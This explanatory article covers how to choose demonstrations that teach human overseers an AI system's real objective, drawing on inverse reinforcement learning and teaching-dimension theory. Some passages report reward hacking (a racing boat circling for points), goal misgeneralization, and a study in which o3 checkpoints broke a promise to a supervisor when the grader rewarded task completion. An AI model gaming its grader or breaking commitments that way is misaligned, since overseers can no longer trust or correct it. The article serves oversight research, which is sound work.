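# Teaching human overseers what an AI is actually optimizing

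## What does it mean to teach someone an AI's objective?

Teaching someone an AI system's objective means showing them examples of its behaviour that let them predict what it will do in other situations. The objective is whatever the system's behaviour tends to maximize, which may differ from what its makers intended. The learner is an overseer, who must judge whether to trust the system and whether to use, correct or stop it. Overseers see only a few of the many runs a system will produce, so what they learn depends a good deal on which runs they see. Research on how to choose those runs draws on robotics and learning theory, and most of its controlled experiments use small simulated robots whose objectives the researchers wrote themselves.

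*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts with the example of a passenger in a self-driving car. The car has to change lanes quickly for a right turn, and it brakes hard to merge behind another vehicle. A passenger who knows that this car puts safety far above speed expects the braking, but a newcomer may be frightened. Hours on an empty highway would not prepare the newcomer, because an aggressive car and a cautious one both keep to their lane at the speed limit until another vehicle is in the way. Huang and colleagues ask only that the passenger understand the car's trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to have the right expectations in traffic they have never seen. The passenger does not have to write down the car's objective or even score its manoeuvres correctly.

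### The delivery robot

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a simulated robot that carries a package across a grid. The robot loses 3 points for crossing mud, gains 3.5 for recharging its battery, and loses 1 for each step. An engineer who has to certify such a robot wants to know how it will balance speed against safety on ground she has not watched it cross.

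Mud crossed, battery recharged and steps taken are features, meaning measurable aspects of a situation. The number attached to each feature is its weight: −3, +3.5 and −1. A reward function is a formula that scores situations or actions, and in nearly all of this research it has the form

R = w·φ

where φ is the list of features, w is the list of weights, and the dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the direct route takes six steps and crosses one patch of mud, while the way round takes eight steps. The direct route scores −3 − 6 = −9 and the way round scores −8, so the robot goes round. If the way round takes ten steps it scores −10, and the robot drives through the mud. By the same arithmetic the robot will go two steps out of its way to recharge, but not four. Only the proportions between the weights matter, since doubling all three would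 leave every choice of route as it was.

A robot's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, describes a robot vacuum that backs away from stairs. Backing away is part of its policy because, in its reward function, a large penalty for falling outweighs the reward for cleaning the dirt near the edge. A demonstration is one recorded run of such behaviour, shown as an example.

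Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring from demonstrations the reward functions that would explain them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed it as a problem for machines, but people do something similar every day. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a manager who sees a new employee arrive on time each morning, concludes that the employee values punctuality, and expects the same at other work events. An overseer can reason about the delivery robot in the same way. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud, the penalty for crossing must be at least that of two steps. If it later drives through mud when the way round would take four extra steps, the penalty is at most that of four. Together, the two demonstrations give a lower and an upper bound on the robot's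 reward weight for mud. If neither included a charging station, the overseer still doesn't know what the robot will do when it reaches one.

This reasoning assumes that the overseer knows which features matter, as do Huang and colleagues. In their 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues told participants, who were members of the public recruited online, what the features were and left them to infer the weights. Brown and Niekum (2018) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that writing the reward as w·φ rules out very little, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the situation. That is true mathematically, but a human learner still has to know about the feature, because someone who has never thought of it cannot learn its weight.

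### Machine teaching as an optimization

Machine teaching is the problem of choosing the smallest or best set of examples that leads a given learner to a known target. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) treats this as an optimization problem. The teacher usually minimizes the number of examples needed to bring the learner close enough to the target, but can also take into account the mental effort each example demands of a person. Alternatively, the teacher can fix the number of examples and look for the set that brings the learner closest to the target.

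When Brown and Niekum applied this formulation to reward functions, they judged the inferred weights by regret, the reward lost by acting on those weights when the outcome is scored by the true ones. They didn't require the exact weights because infinitely many reward functions explain any optimal policy. Regret works just as well for judging an overseer's predictions. Someone who expects the delivery robot to take the ten-step way round, when it actually crosses the mud, is off by one point. Someone who believes the penalty for mud is 2.5 steps instead of 3 loses nothing in a choice between one patch of mud and a detour, because detours on a grid always add an even number of steps.

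Every problem of this kind has a target, a learner model and a selection of examples. The target is what the learner should end up with, whether a set of weights or a run of correct predictions. The learner model is the teacher's assumption about how the learner draws conclusions from examples. If that assumption is wrong, even a true example can mislead the learner. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin. A learner who fits the line exactly to the data gets the slope from a single true point. Another learner, who uses a common statistical safeguard that pulls estimates toward zero, gets the wrong slope from the same point. To correct for this, the teacher has to move the point off the line, which makes the example false.

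Selection means choosing examples from those available. Huang and colleagues use an algorithm to search over traffic situations, then record what the car does in each one it picks. The algorithm controls only which situations the passenger sees, so every demonstration shows the car's genuine behaviour.

A teacher who knows the target may still be unable to teach it just by stating it. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks at a glance but cannot transfer that ability directly to a student, and so teaches by choosing rock samples. Reward functions raise a similar difficulty. Lee and colleagues argue that people may struggle to work out the best behaviour from a list of numbers, especially when there are many features or when a feature, such as aggressiveness in driving, is hard to define.

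Much of the literature is about people teaching machines, rather than the reverse. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, for instance, select environments and feedback that convey a person's wishes to a simulated agent. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a problem with such teaching, which is a gap between what a robot has learned and what its human teacher thinks it has learned. One way to close that gap is to swap the roles, so that the machine teaches the person. The same formulas apply after the swap, but experiments are needed to test whether people infer objectives as the formulas assume.

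### The reward, the objective and the intention

In the delivery-robot study, the researchers wrote the weights and computed the best routes from them, so we know which objective each demonstration reflects. With a system that has learned its behaviour, what its makers wanted, the reward they used in training, and the objective the finished system pursues can all differ. Rudner and Toner (2021) draw much the same distinctions in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* with their "ideal", "design" and "revealed" specifications, although the revealed specification refers to observed behaviour, which covers only the situations that have come up so far.

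In one example, the designers of a boat in a racing video game wanted it to race but rewarded it for points, and it earned the most points by circling endlessly in a harbour and repeatedly setting itself on fire. The fault was in the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a case in which the reward was correct. A simulated agent earned points only for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it had a partner that knew the order. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always took the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses. With the expert partner, following it and visiting the spheres in the right order had been the same behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term goal misspecification for failures like the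 boat's and goal misgeneralization for failures like the sphere-seeking agent's.

Language models present the same ambiguity. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's outputs. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval looks the same as one that pursues the intended task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two in training checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, taken from a run without safety training. They trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. Some copies read that the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership prefers honesty, while the others read the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87%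 of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards completion, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. An overseer could not have detected this dependence from ordinary transcripts, in which the grader and developers agree.

Someone who has the full training reward may still not know what it teaches a model. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compares what one language model learned from three open-source reward models, which are programs that score replies in place of human raters. All three were meant to reward general dialogue quality. The language model learned to refuse unsafe requests from one reward model and to hedge and add disclaimers from a smaller, related one, a difference that the scores alone did not show.

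An overseer therefore has to learn the objective that the system pursues. Examples chosen to convey the training reward would present Shah and colleagues' agent as seeking spheres, and the overseer would mispredict its behavior exactly when its partner was wrong. The system's objective can then be compared with the one its makers intended. The system is misaligned if the two differ in a way that changes what it does.

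### Teaching, testing and auditing

Examples can reach an overseer through teaching, testing or auditing, which differ in what people know beforehand. In teaching, whoever selects the examples already knows the system's objective. In testing, the overseer chooses her own cases and checks whether the system behaves as she wants, so she must know what she wants but doesn't need to know the system's objective. Larian and colleagues credit earlier work with a formal version of this, "machine testing", which checks whether a learned reward is aligned across several environments. In auditing, nobody yet knows the objective, and the investigators may not know which cases are worth trying.

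Zhu and colleagues calculate how many fewer examples a learner needs when whoever selects them knows the answer. The learner wants to locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, and each example shows whether a given number falls above or below it. She needs about a thousand examples if they are drawn at random, and about ten if she picks them herself, because she can halve the remaining range each time. A teacher needs to show her only two, one just below the cut-off and one just above, but has to know the cut-off to choose them.

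The theoretical results on how few examples can convey a reward function also assume a teacher with privileged knowledge. *Teaching Multiple Inverse Reinforcement Learners* states that the standard methods require the teacher to know both the target reward and the learner model. Brown and Niekum therefore use the size of an optimal teaching set as a lower bound on the number of questions a learner must ask when she chooses them herself. An overseer testing a system needs at least as many cases as the optimal teaching set contains, and may need many more.

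An auditor may not even know which features to look for, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) illustrates. In November 2025, after users complained about the manner of GPT-5.1, staff checked its verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, which did not look alarming. When the habit grew with GPT-5.4, they traced much of it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". They found the cause by comparing training outputs with and without creature words. A reward meant to encourage a playful style had scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined, and the habit had spread to responses where that reward never applied. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it showed the habit too. Nobody had thought to list creature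 words as a feature or meant to give them any weight, so nobody could have picked out a few transcripts to teach a new overseer what the model had learned until the investigation was done.

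## How few examples can pin down an objective in theory?

The standard measure of how few examples can suffice is the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined it for rules that answer yes or no, such as a rule for when a robot enters a room. The teacher and the learner start with the same list of candidate rules, but only the teacher knows which one is true. The teacher shows the learner situations together with the right answers, and can stop once a single candidate fits them all. The teaching dimension of the list is the number of examples that its hardest rule takes:

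TD(C) = max over c in C of the size of the smallest set of examples that fits c and no other rule in C

where C is the list of candidates and c is one rule on it. The examples must work for any learner who keeps to rules that fit them. Otherwise the teacher and the learner could agree on a code beforehand, in which the seventeenth situation stands for the seventeenth rule, and one example would always be enough.

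Zhu and colleagues' example of a cut-off between 0 and 1 can be made exact by choosing the cut-off from 1,000 whole numbers. As before, a teacher needs two examples, and a learner who picks her own questions needs about ten. If the rule answers yes from 620 upward, a learner who sees numbers drawn at random has to wait until both 619 and 620 come up, which takes about 1,500 draws on average. With 10,000 possible cut-offs, learning from random numbers takes about 15,000 draws and learning by asking takes 14 questions, but the teacher still needs only two examples.

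Other lists are much harder to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a list that has 1,001 candidate rules when there are 1,000 situations. One rule answers yes everywhere, and each of the others answers no in exactly one situation. The teacher can identify any rule that has an exception by showing that exception. To teach the rule without exceptions, the teacher has to go through all 1,000 situations, because any one left out could be the exception. An overseer who wants to be certain that a system never misbehaves, and who regards any single lapse as possible, faces the same problem. Only the rule without exceptions causes this difficulty, so if the learner can rule it out in advance, one example is enough to teach any rule left on the list.

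A much longer list can be easy to teach if its rules share a simple structure. Suppose a robot enters a room only when certain conditions hold, and that 100 yes-or-no conditions might matter but only three do. There are more than 10^47 possible rules of this kind, yet Goldman and Kearns's method teaches the right one with five examples. The robot enters in two of them, which share the three relevant conditions but reverse the other 97, proving that none of the 97 matters. Each of the other three examples copies the first but changes a different relevant condition, and the robot stays out. But a compact rule isn't always easy to teach. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that fairly short formulas built from "and" and "or" can require exponentially many examples.

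When examples are picked at random, the number a learner needs depends on a different measure, the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of situations for which the candidate rules give every possible combination of yes and no answers. For cut-offs it is 1, because no cut-off gives a yes to a smaller number and a no to a larger one. Either measure can be larger than the other. The list with one exceptionless rule has a VC dimension of 1 but a teaching dimension of 1,000. Goldman and Kearns describe a list with the opposite pattern, in which each rule has its own identifying situation and its answers to a few extra situations encode its number in binary. With 1,024 such rules, the teaching dimension is 1 and the VC dimension is 10.

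Zhu and colleagues report a closer connection for a variant called the recursive teaching dimension, which assumes the learner knows how the teacher picks examples. This variant grows no faster than the square of the VC dimension, and theorists suspect that the growth is only linear. That question bears on sample compression, which asks how many labelled examples a learner must keep from a larger set to recover all the labels. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) proved in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* that on the order of d² log² d examples are enough for any class of VC dimension d. The previous bound was exponential in d. The conjectured bound proportional to d remains open, according to *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026). *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (2025) proves limits on what a teacher can achieve by adding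 examples greedily. These results all concern yes-or-no rules, so they don't establish how many examples are needed to pin down a reward function.

*Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments* (Walsh and Goschin, 2012) extended the teaching dimension to tasks where each choice affects the next, as in a robot's behaviour. The teacher in that paper can follow different policies to teach different parts of an environment. When someone explains an existing system to an overseer, though, every demonstration has to follow the system's own policy.

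### From choices to inequalities

The delivery robot's penalty for mud works like a cut-off, so two demonstrations are enough to pin it down, one on each side of the point where the robot switches from driving around the mud to driving through it.

To see this in symbols, let m be the weight on crossing mud and s the weight on taking a step. The direct route takes six steps and scores m + 6s. If the robot chooses an eight-step way round instead, then

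8s ≥ m + 6s, which simplifies to m ≤ 2s.

With a step worth −1, this puts m at −2 or below, so mud costs at least two steps. If the way round takes ten steps and the robot drives through the mud, then

m + 6s ≥ 10s, which simplifies to m ≥ 4s

and mud costs at most four steps. The two inequalities also imply that 4s ≤ 2s, which is possible only if s is zero or negative. An overseer who didn't know whether steps were a cost or a benefit could work that out from the same two demonstrations.

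The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form the behavioural equivalence class, the set of reward functions under which the behaviour shown would be optimal. On grids with one patch of mud, every penalty strictly between two and four steps predicts the same routes, so the overseer doesn't have to narrow it down further. If she thought the penalty was exactly two or four steps, she would expect the robot to be indifferent between two routes when it actually prefers one.

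Brown and Niekum give the general form of the inequality, which goes back to Ng and Russell's work on inverse reinforcement learning:

w·(μ(s,a) − μ(s,b)) ≥ 0

Here s is a situation in the demonstration, a is the action the robot took, and b is any other action it could have taken. The term μ(s,a) lists the expected total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows its usual policy, with later amounts counting for less. The inequality means only that action a must have been at least as good as action b.

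A single demonstration gives one inequality for every alternative at every step, although many repeat each other. In their 2021 version of the delivery task, Lee and colleagues gave the robot 26 points for a delivery and let it quit at any time. One run took ten actions, including a two-step detour around mud. An overseer can infer from it that mud is at least as bad as two extra steps, and that a delivery is worth at least ten points, since otherwise the robot would have quit. The overseer can't infer the exact value of a delivery, because a robot that earned 11 points for one would have acted the same way.

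How much a demonstration reveals depends on where it starts. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a six-cell grid where a robot has to reach the top-left corner and the cell next to that corner is grey. From one starting point, the robot's route shows only that grey cells are no better than white ones. From the top-right corner, the robot takes four moves around the grey cell instead of two through it. This route shows that the penalty for a grey cell is at least 2.539 times the penalty for a white one, and the resulting inequalities define the whole equivalence class.

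With two features, the possible weights form a wedge with at most two edges, so two inequalities are always enough. With three or more features, they form a cone that can have any number of faces. The number of examples needed then depends on how many different trade-offs the environment forces the robot to make, as well as on the number of features.

### Shrinking the remaining volume

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) chose the demonstrations that rule out the most weights. To estimate the volume of weights that remains, their algorithm scatters random points through a box containing all the weights under consideration and calculates the proportion that satisfy the inequalities so far. It then tries a demonstration from each possible starting point, adds the one that reduces the volume most, and repeats.

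Cakmak and Lopes tested the algorithm on four navigation tasks with three features each, using a program as the learner. In one task, crossing dark ground was penalized more than crossing light ground, and the algorithm needed only one demonstration. It started the robot where a long route over light ground was only slightly better than a short one over dark ground. A learner shown demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well on two of the tasks, and about eight times as many on the other two.

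Volume is a poor guide to when teaching is complete. All the weights in a large region may predict the same behaviour, while even a small region may include weights that predict different behaviour. If the overseer knows that the robot treats crossing mud as equivalent to between 3.9 and 4.1 extra steps, little volume is left, but she still can't predict whether it will make a four-step detour. Brown and Niekum point out that a teacher would have to tune the stopping threshold separately for every environment. If the threshold is too low, the algorithm never stops, and if it is too high, the algorithm stops before the learner can predict the robot's behaviour.

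Ties cause a more serious failure. Suppose the robot loses six points by crossing two patches of mud on the direct route, and the way round takes six extra steps. Both routes score the same, and the teacher shows the robot taking each one once. The two demonstrations give opposite inequalities, so a patch of mud must be exactly as bad as three steps. If the overseer also has to learn the weight on recharging, the weights still possible form a flat sheet in three-dimensional space. A flat sheet has no volume, so the algorithm estimates zero uncertainty and stops, even if no demonstration has included a charging station.

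Random sampling has a similar effect when there are many features. The region that fits the demonstrations can be so thin that none of the random points lands in it, and the algorithm again finds nothing left to teach. Using more points delays this but makes the algorithm much slower.

### Set Cover Optimal Teaching

Brown and Niekum make sure that the demonstrations supply every inequality that matters, instead of measuring volume. This turns teaching into a set cover problem, where the aim is to cover every item on a list using as few of the available sets as possible. Goldman and Kearns had already shown that finding the smallest teaching set for a yes-or-no rule is also a set cover problem, in which the items are the wrong rules and each example covers the ones it rules out. In Brown and Niekum's version, the items are inequalities and each demonstration covers the ones it implies.

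Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching, has five steps:

1. Compute the robot's best policy from its true weights, along with the feature totals that follow from each action in each situation.
2. Write down the inequalities that define the policy's behavioural equivalence class.
3. Remove every inequality that the others already imply. For the delivery robot, "mud costs at least two steps" makes "mud costs something" redundant.
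4. Run the policy from every possible starting point and record which of the remaining inequalities each run supplies.
5. Pick the run that supplies the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

Brown and Niekum compared this algorithm with the volume method on 20 random 9×9 grids with eight features. Each demonstration was a single state-action pair, meaning one cell and the move the robot makes there. The learner, a program, inferred the most likely reward function from the pairs and used it to plan its moves. The error rate is the percentage of cells in which it chose a wrong move.

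| Method | State-action pairs | Wrong actions | Reward lost | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 points | 5.15 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million points | 6.65 | 19.6% | 1.076 | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10 million points | 8.45 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 10,291 |
| Set cover | 17.16 | 0.67% | 0.001 | 0.97 |
| Set cover, redundant inequalities kept | 66.74 | 0.62% | 0.001 | 12.4 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 10.1% | 0.015 | 0 |

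Set cover was far more accurate than the best volume run and took about one second instead of nearly three hours. It also used twice as many examples, so some of its advantage comes from showing more. The random pairs are a fairer comparison because there were about as many of them, and they left the learner with 15 times as many wrong moves as set cover did. Most of those extra mistakes had little effect on reward, since the learner lost only 0.015 on average. Careful selection therefore matters more to an overseer who needs to predict every move than to one who worries only about errors that lose a lot of reward.

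Removing redundant inequalities cut the number of examples by about three quarters, but 17 pairs is still a lot for a grid of 81 cells. In a separate test on 6×6 grids, where each demonstration was a run of up to six moves, set cover chose more demonstrations as the number of features grew. The volume method's count levelled off and even fell slightly, because its estimates became unreliable.

A learner that chooses its own questions can sometimes do nearly as well as one taught by a teacher who knows the answer. On 100 random 10×10 grids, Brown and Niekum compared set cover, the teacher's method, with three ways for a learner to choose questions. One asked where the learner's current guess might plausibly lose the most reward, and it came close to set cover. Another asked where the learner was least sure which action was best, and in the long run it did no better than asking at random. So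 the gap between teacher and questioner can be much smaller than in the cut-off problem, where the teacher needed two examples and the questioner ten, but only if the questions are well chosen.

### What the guarantee covers

Brown and Niekum describe their algorithm as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the minimum number of demonstrations, where 1 − 1/e is about 63%. This figure comes from a standard guarantee about the coverage that greedy selection achieves, which doesn't limit the number of demonstrations in the way the wording suggests.

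Suppose the best possible set has five demonstrations and covers 20 inequalities. Together, those five can cover whatever remains uncovered at any point, so at least one of them covers a fifth or more of it, and the greedy choice covers at least as much. After one pick, at most four fifths of the inequalities remain uncovered, and after five picks at most (4/5)^5, or 33%. For a best set of k demonstrations, at most (1 − 1/k)^k remains after k picks, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy selection therefore covers at least 63% of what the best set of the same size covers. Cakmak and Lopes prove a guarantee with the same constant for the volume that their method rules out.

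Covering all the inequalities can take longer. If there are n of them, at most n(1 − 1/k)^t remain after t picks, which falls below one by the time t reaches k ln n. In the example, greedy selection might need as many as 15 demonstrations where five would do. Goldman and Kearns cite a bound of this type, which puts the greedy method within a logarithmic factor of the smallest cover. If the 63% guarantee applied to the number of demonstrations, greedy selection would need fewer than eight, but that isn't guaranteed.

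The 17.16 pairs are enough to teach those grids, but a smaller set might also work. If so, the algorithm's count overstates the minimum number of questions a learner would have to ask, which is one of the quantities Brown and Niekum use it to estimate. Computing the true minimum is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

Some learners also don't need every inequality. If an overseer knew that the delivery robot's penalty for mud was between zero and six steps and guessed the middle of the range, she would be correct before seeing the robot move. Set cover and the teaching dimension both allow for the worst case, a learner who might settle on any weights that fit the demonstrations.

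### What the theory assumes

These results assume a learner who draws every valid inference from a demonstration, combines it with all the earlier ones, and works out the robot's best action in a new situation. Lee and colleagues doubted that people could do this with the demonstrations that set cover selects. Those demonstrations tend to show the robot choosing between nearly equal options, which makes them the most informative but may also make them the hardest to interpret. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) observe in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* that neither Cakmak and Lopes nor Brown and Niekum specify an order for the demonstrations. The order could matter a great deal to a learner who can't take in the whole set at once.

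Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a simulated learner that adjusts its weights a little after each demonstration. The teacher has the learner's current weights and exact update rule, and picks the demonstration that will move the weights closest to the target. Getting within a distance ε of the target takes on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes about the same number of additional demonstrations. The proof requires that a demonstration pushing the learner in nearly the right direction is always available. Nobody has this much information about a human overseer. Zayanov and colleagues dropped the assumption that the teacher has the update rule, and instead let it observe one run of the learner's behaviour per round. They tested their method in a simulated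 driving environment, also with a program as the learner.

The inequalities also depend on the robot behaving optimally. If it mistakenly drives through mud when a two-step detour was available, the overseer will infer that the penalty for mud is at most two steps. If an earlier two-step detour had shown that the penalty is at least two, the overseer will conclude that it is exactly two, and no later demonstration can restore the true value of three. To allow for errors, researchers often replace the inequalities with probabilities, so that a better action is more likely but not certain. Larian and colleagues use such a model, with a setting for how reliably the better option is chosen. The strict inequalities return when that setting goes to infinity, and Brown and Niekum's guarantee applies only in that limit.

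Another assumption is that the learner knows all the features and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. Narayan's work on teaching people what a robot vacuum will do still relies on this assumption. If the delivery robot goes around a patch of mud because there is a staircase beside it, an overseer who hasn't thought of stairs will attribute the detour to the mud. The inequality she infers will be false, even though the demonstration was accurate and the robot behaved optimally. Tests of alignment built on these inequalities carry the same risk.

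Finally, most of the theory assumes a single fixed environment. Larian and colleagues proved in 2026 that even unlimited feedback from one environment leaves some uncertainty about the reward. On grids with one patch of mud, the overseer can only tell that the delivery robot's penalty is between two and four steps, however many runs she watches. With three patches in a row, she would see the robot take an eight-step detour to avoid them but not a ten-step one, which narrows the penalty for each patch to between 2⅔ and 3⅓ steps. Larian and colleagues therefore extended set cover to choose the environments first and then the feedback within them. In simulations, learners taught this way lost less reward in new environments than learners who received the same amount of feedback chosen uniformly.

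They also compared demonstrations with other kinds of feedback, such as being told which of two routes is better. With a budget of five items, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most, because each one supplies many inequalities while a comparison supplies only one. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them further than demonstrations. A demonstration shows only that the chosen route is at least as good as the alternatives, whereas comparisons can also rank routes the robot would never take.

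## What can behaviour never reveal about an objective?

An overseer who could watch a system forever would still be unsure of its objective. Ng and Russell point out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* that infinitely many reward functions explain any policy. One that gives zero for everything explains every policy, because all of a robot's routes are then equally good and whichever one it takes is optimal. The delivery robot's two demonstrations put its penalty for mud between two and four steps, but they also fit a robot that gives no weight to mud or steps.

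Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that more demonstrations cannot rule out the all-zero reward, because it fits any behaviour. They therefore assume that some outcomes are worth more to the agent than others. Ng and Russell made a similar choice by preferring reward functions under which the observed policy clearly outperforms the alternatives. An overseer can reasonably do the same, but she is then relying on an assumption as well as on what she has seen.

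### Ambiguities that never change behaviour

Amin and Singh compare rescaling a reward function to counting money in cents instead of dollars. Adding the same amount to the reward for every situation is just as harmless in their model, where the agent collects rewards indefinitely. They treat rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 as equivalent to 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, because subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 turns the first set into the second. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that adding a constant is safe only under conditions that control the length of a run. The delivery robot's run ends when it delivers the package. If it received an extra 2 points per step, it would gain a point with each step instead of losing one, so it would score more by wandering than by delivering.

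A less obvious change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every situation a number Φ, its potential, and pays the robot for moving to a higher one:

R′ = R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

where R is the original reward, R′ is the new one, and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. The potential is zero where a run ends.

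Suppose there is no discounting, so γ is 1, and let the potential of each cell be minus its distance from the destination. A step towards the destination raises the potential by 1, which cancels the usual cost of a step. A step away lowers it by 1, so that step costs 2. The three routes from the earlier examples then score as follows:

| Route | Original score | Shaped score |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps, one patch of mud | −9 | −3 |
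| Eight steps, no mud | −8 | −2 |
| Ten steps, no mud | −10 | −4 |

Every score rises by six, the distance from the start to the destination, so the robot makes the same choices as before. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, as noted in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022). An overseer would make the same predictions whether she believed that the robot loses a point for every step or that it loses points only when it steps away from the destination.

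Occasional mistakes make behaviour more informative. If the robot takes much worse routes less often than slightly worse ones, its error rates indicate how much the routes differ in value. But according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even unlimited data of this kind cannot distinguish a reward function from its shaped versions.

### Ambiguities that matter in a new environment

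Skalse and colleagues propose that an ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. An overseer who only has to predict routes on familiar grids can therefore tolerate more ambiguity than one who has to predict behaviour somewhere new.

Shah and colleagues give an example in which a program learns Alice's preferences from two flight bookings. Both times, she picks a nonstop night flight over alternatives that all have a stop. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for a stop and −3 for flying at night. The program instead infers weights of 1, −5 and 2, which explain both bookings as well as the true ones do because the penalty for stops decides each choice. If all the flights were nonstop, the program would choose an expensive one at night, although Alice would want a cheap one by day.

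A new environment can also change what an action leads to. A robot driving up an icy ramp might reach the top half the time and slide back down the other half. Suppose one reward function gives 2 points for reaching the top and 0 for sliding down, and another gives the reverse. The attempt is worth 1 point on average under both, so an overseer can't tell from the robot's behaviour which reward function is right. Once the robot has tyres that grip, driving up the ramp earns 2 points under the first and 0 under the second.

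Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If an action's possible outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly could assign that action any value there. Their proof applies when the reward can depend in any way on where each action leads. An overseer who knows that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features has far fewer possibilities to consider.

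### Separating the objective from the competence

All of this assumes that the robot chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They focus on machines that learn from people, whose decisions are often biased, but the argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, the process that turns the reward function into choices. Observers see only the choices, and any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner.

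A robot that drives through mud instead of taking a two-step detour may have a small penalty for mud, may have missed the detour, or may wrongly believe the detour is blocked, for instance because its map shows a wall there. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward function can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model of the situation leaves out.

A robot with the signs of all the delivery robot's weights reversed would take the same routes if its planner picked the worst route instead of the best. Mud would be worth +3 and each step +1, so the direct route would score 9 and the eight-step way round would score 8, and the robot would go round because that scored less. Watching it on more grids wouldn't distinguish it from the original, because the two would take the same routes on those too.

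One reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function generates the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. But some useless explanations are barely longer than that program. In one, the reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and follows the policy. In another, the planner maximizes immediate reward, which is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else.

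Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an explanation people would find reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of that effect and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is a conjecture, and it probably fails for the delivery robot. The robot's behaviour on any number of grids follows from three weights and a standard route-finding program, which may well be the shortest description of its policy. Program length also depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their result is false in some contrived languages. The reversed robot is harder to dismiss because its description needs only two extra minus signs, so preferring simpler descriptions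 would barely favour the original.

All these explanations predict the same behaviour only while the planner stays the same. If engineers improve the route-finding of the robot that drove through mud, it will start taking the detour if it had previously failed to find it, but will keep driving through the mud if the penalty for doing so was small. An overseer who has to anticipate what a more capable version of a system will do therefore needs to know which explanation is right.

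People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that nobody could have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The assumptions may not suit an AI system. Engineers can check how a planner works if they wrote it themselves, but a system that learned its behaviour has no such planner.

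### Means and ends

Even if a system plans well, an overseer can mistake a means for an end. A robot that stops at a charging station may gain points for recharging, as the delivery robot does, or it may need the charge to finish its delivery. If engineers gave it a battery that never ran down, it would keep stopping only if it gained points for recharging.

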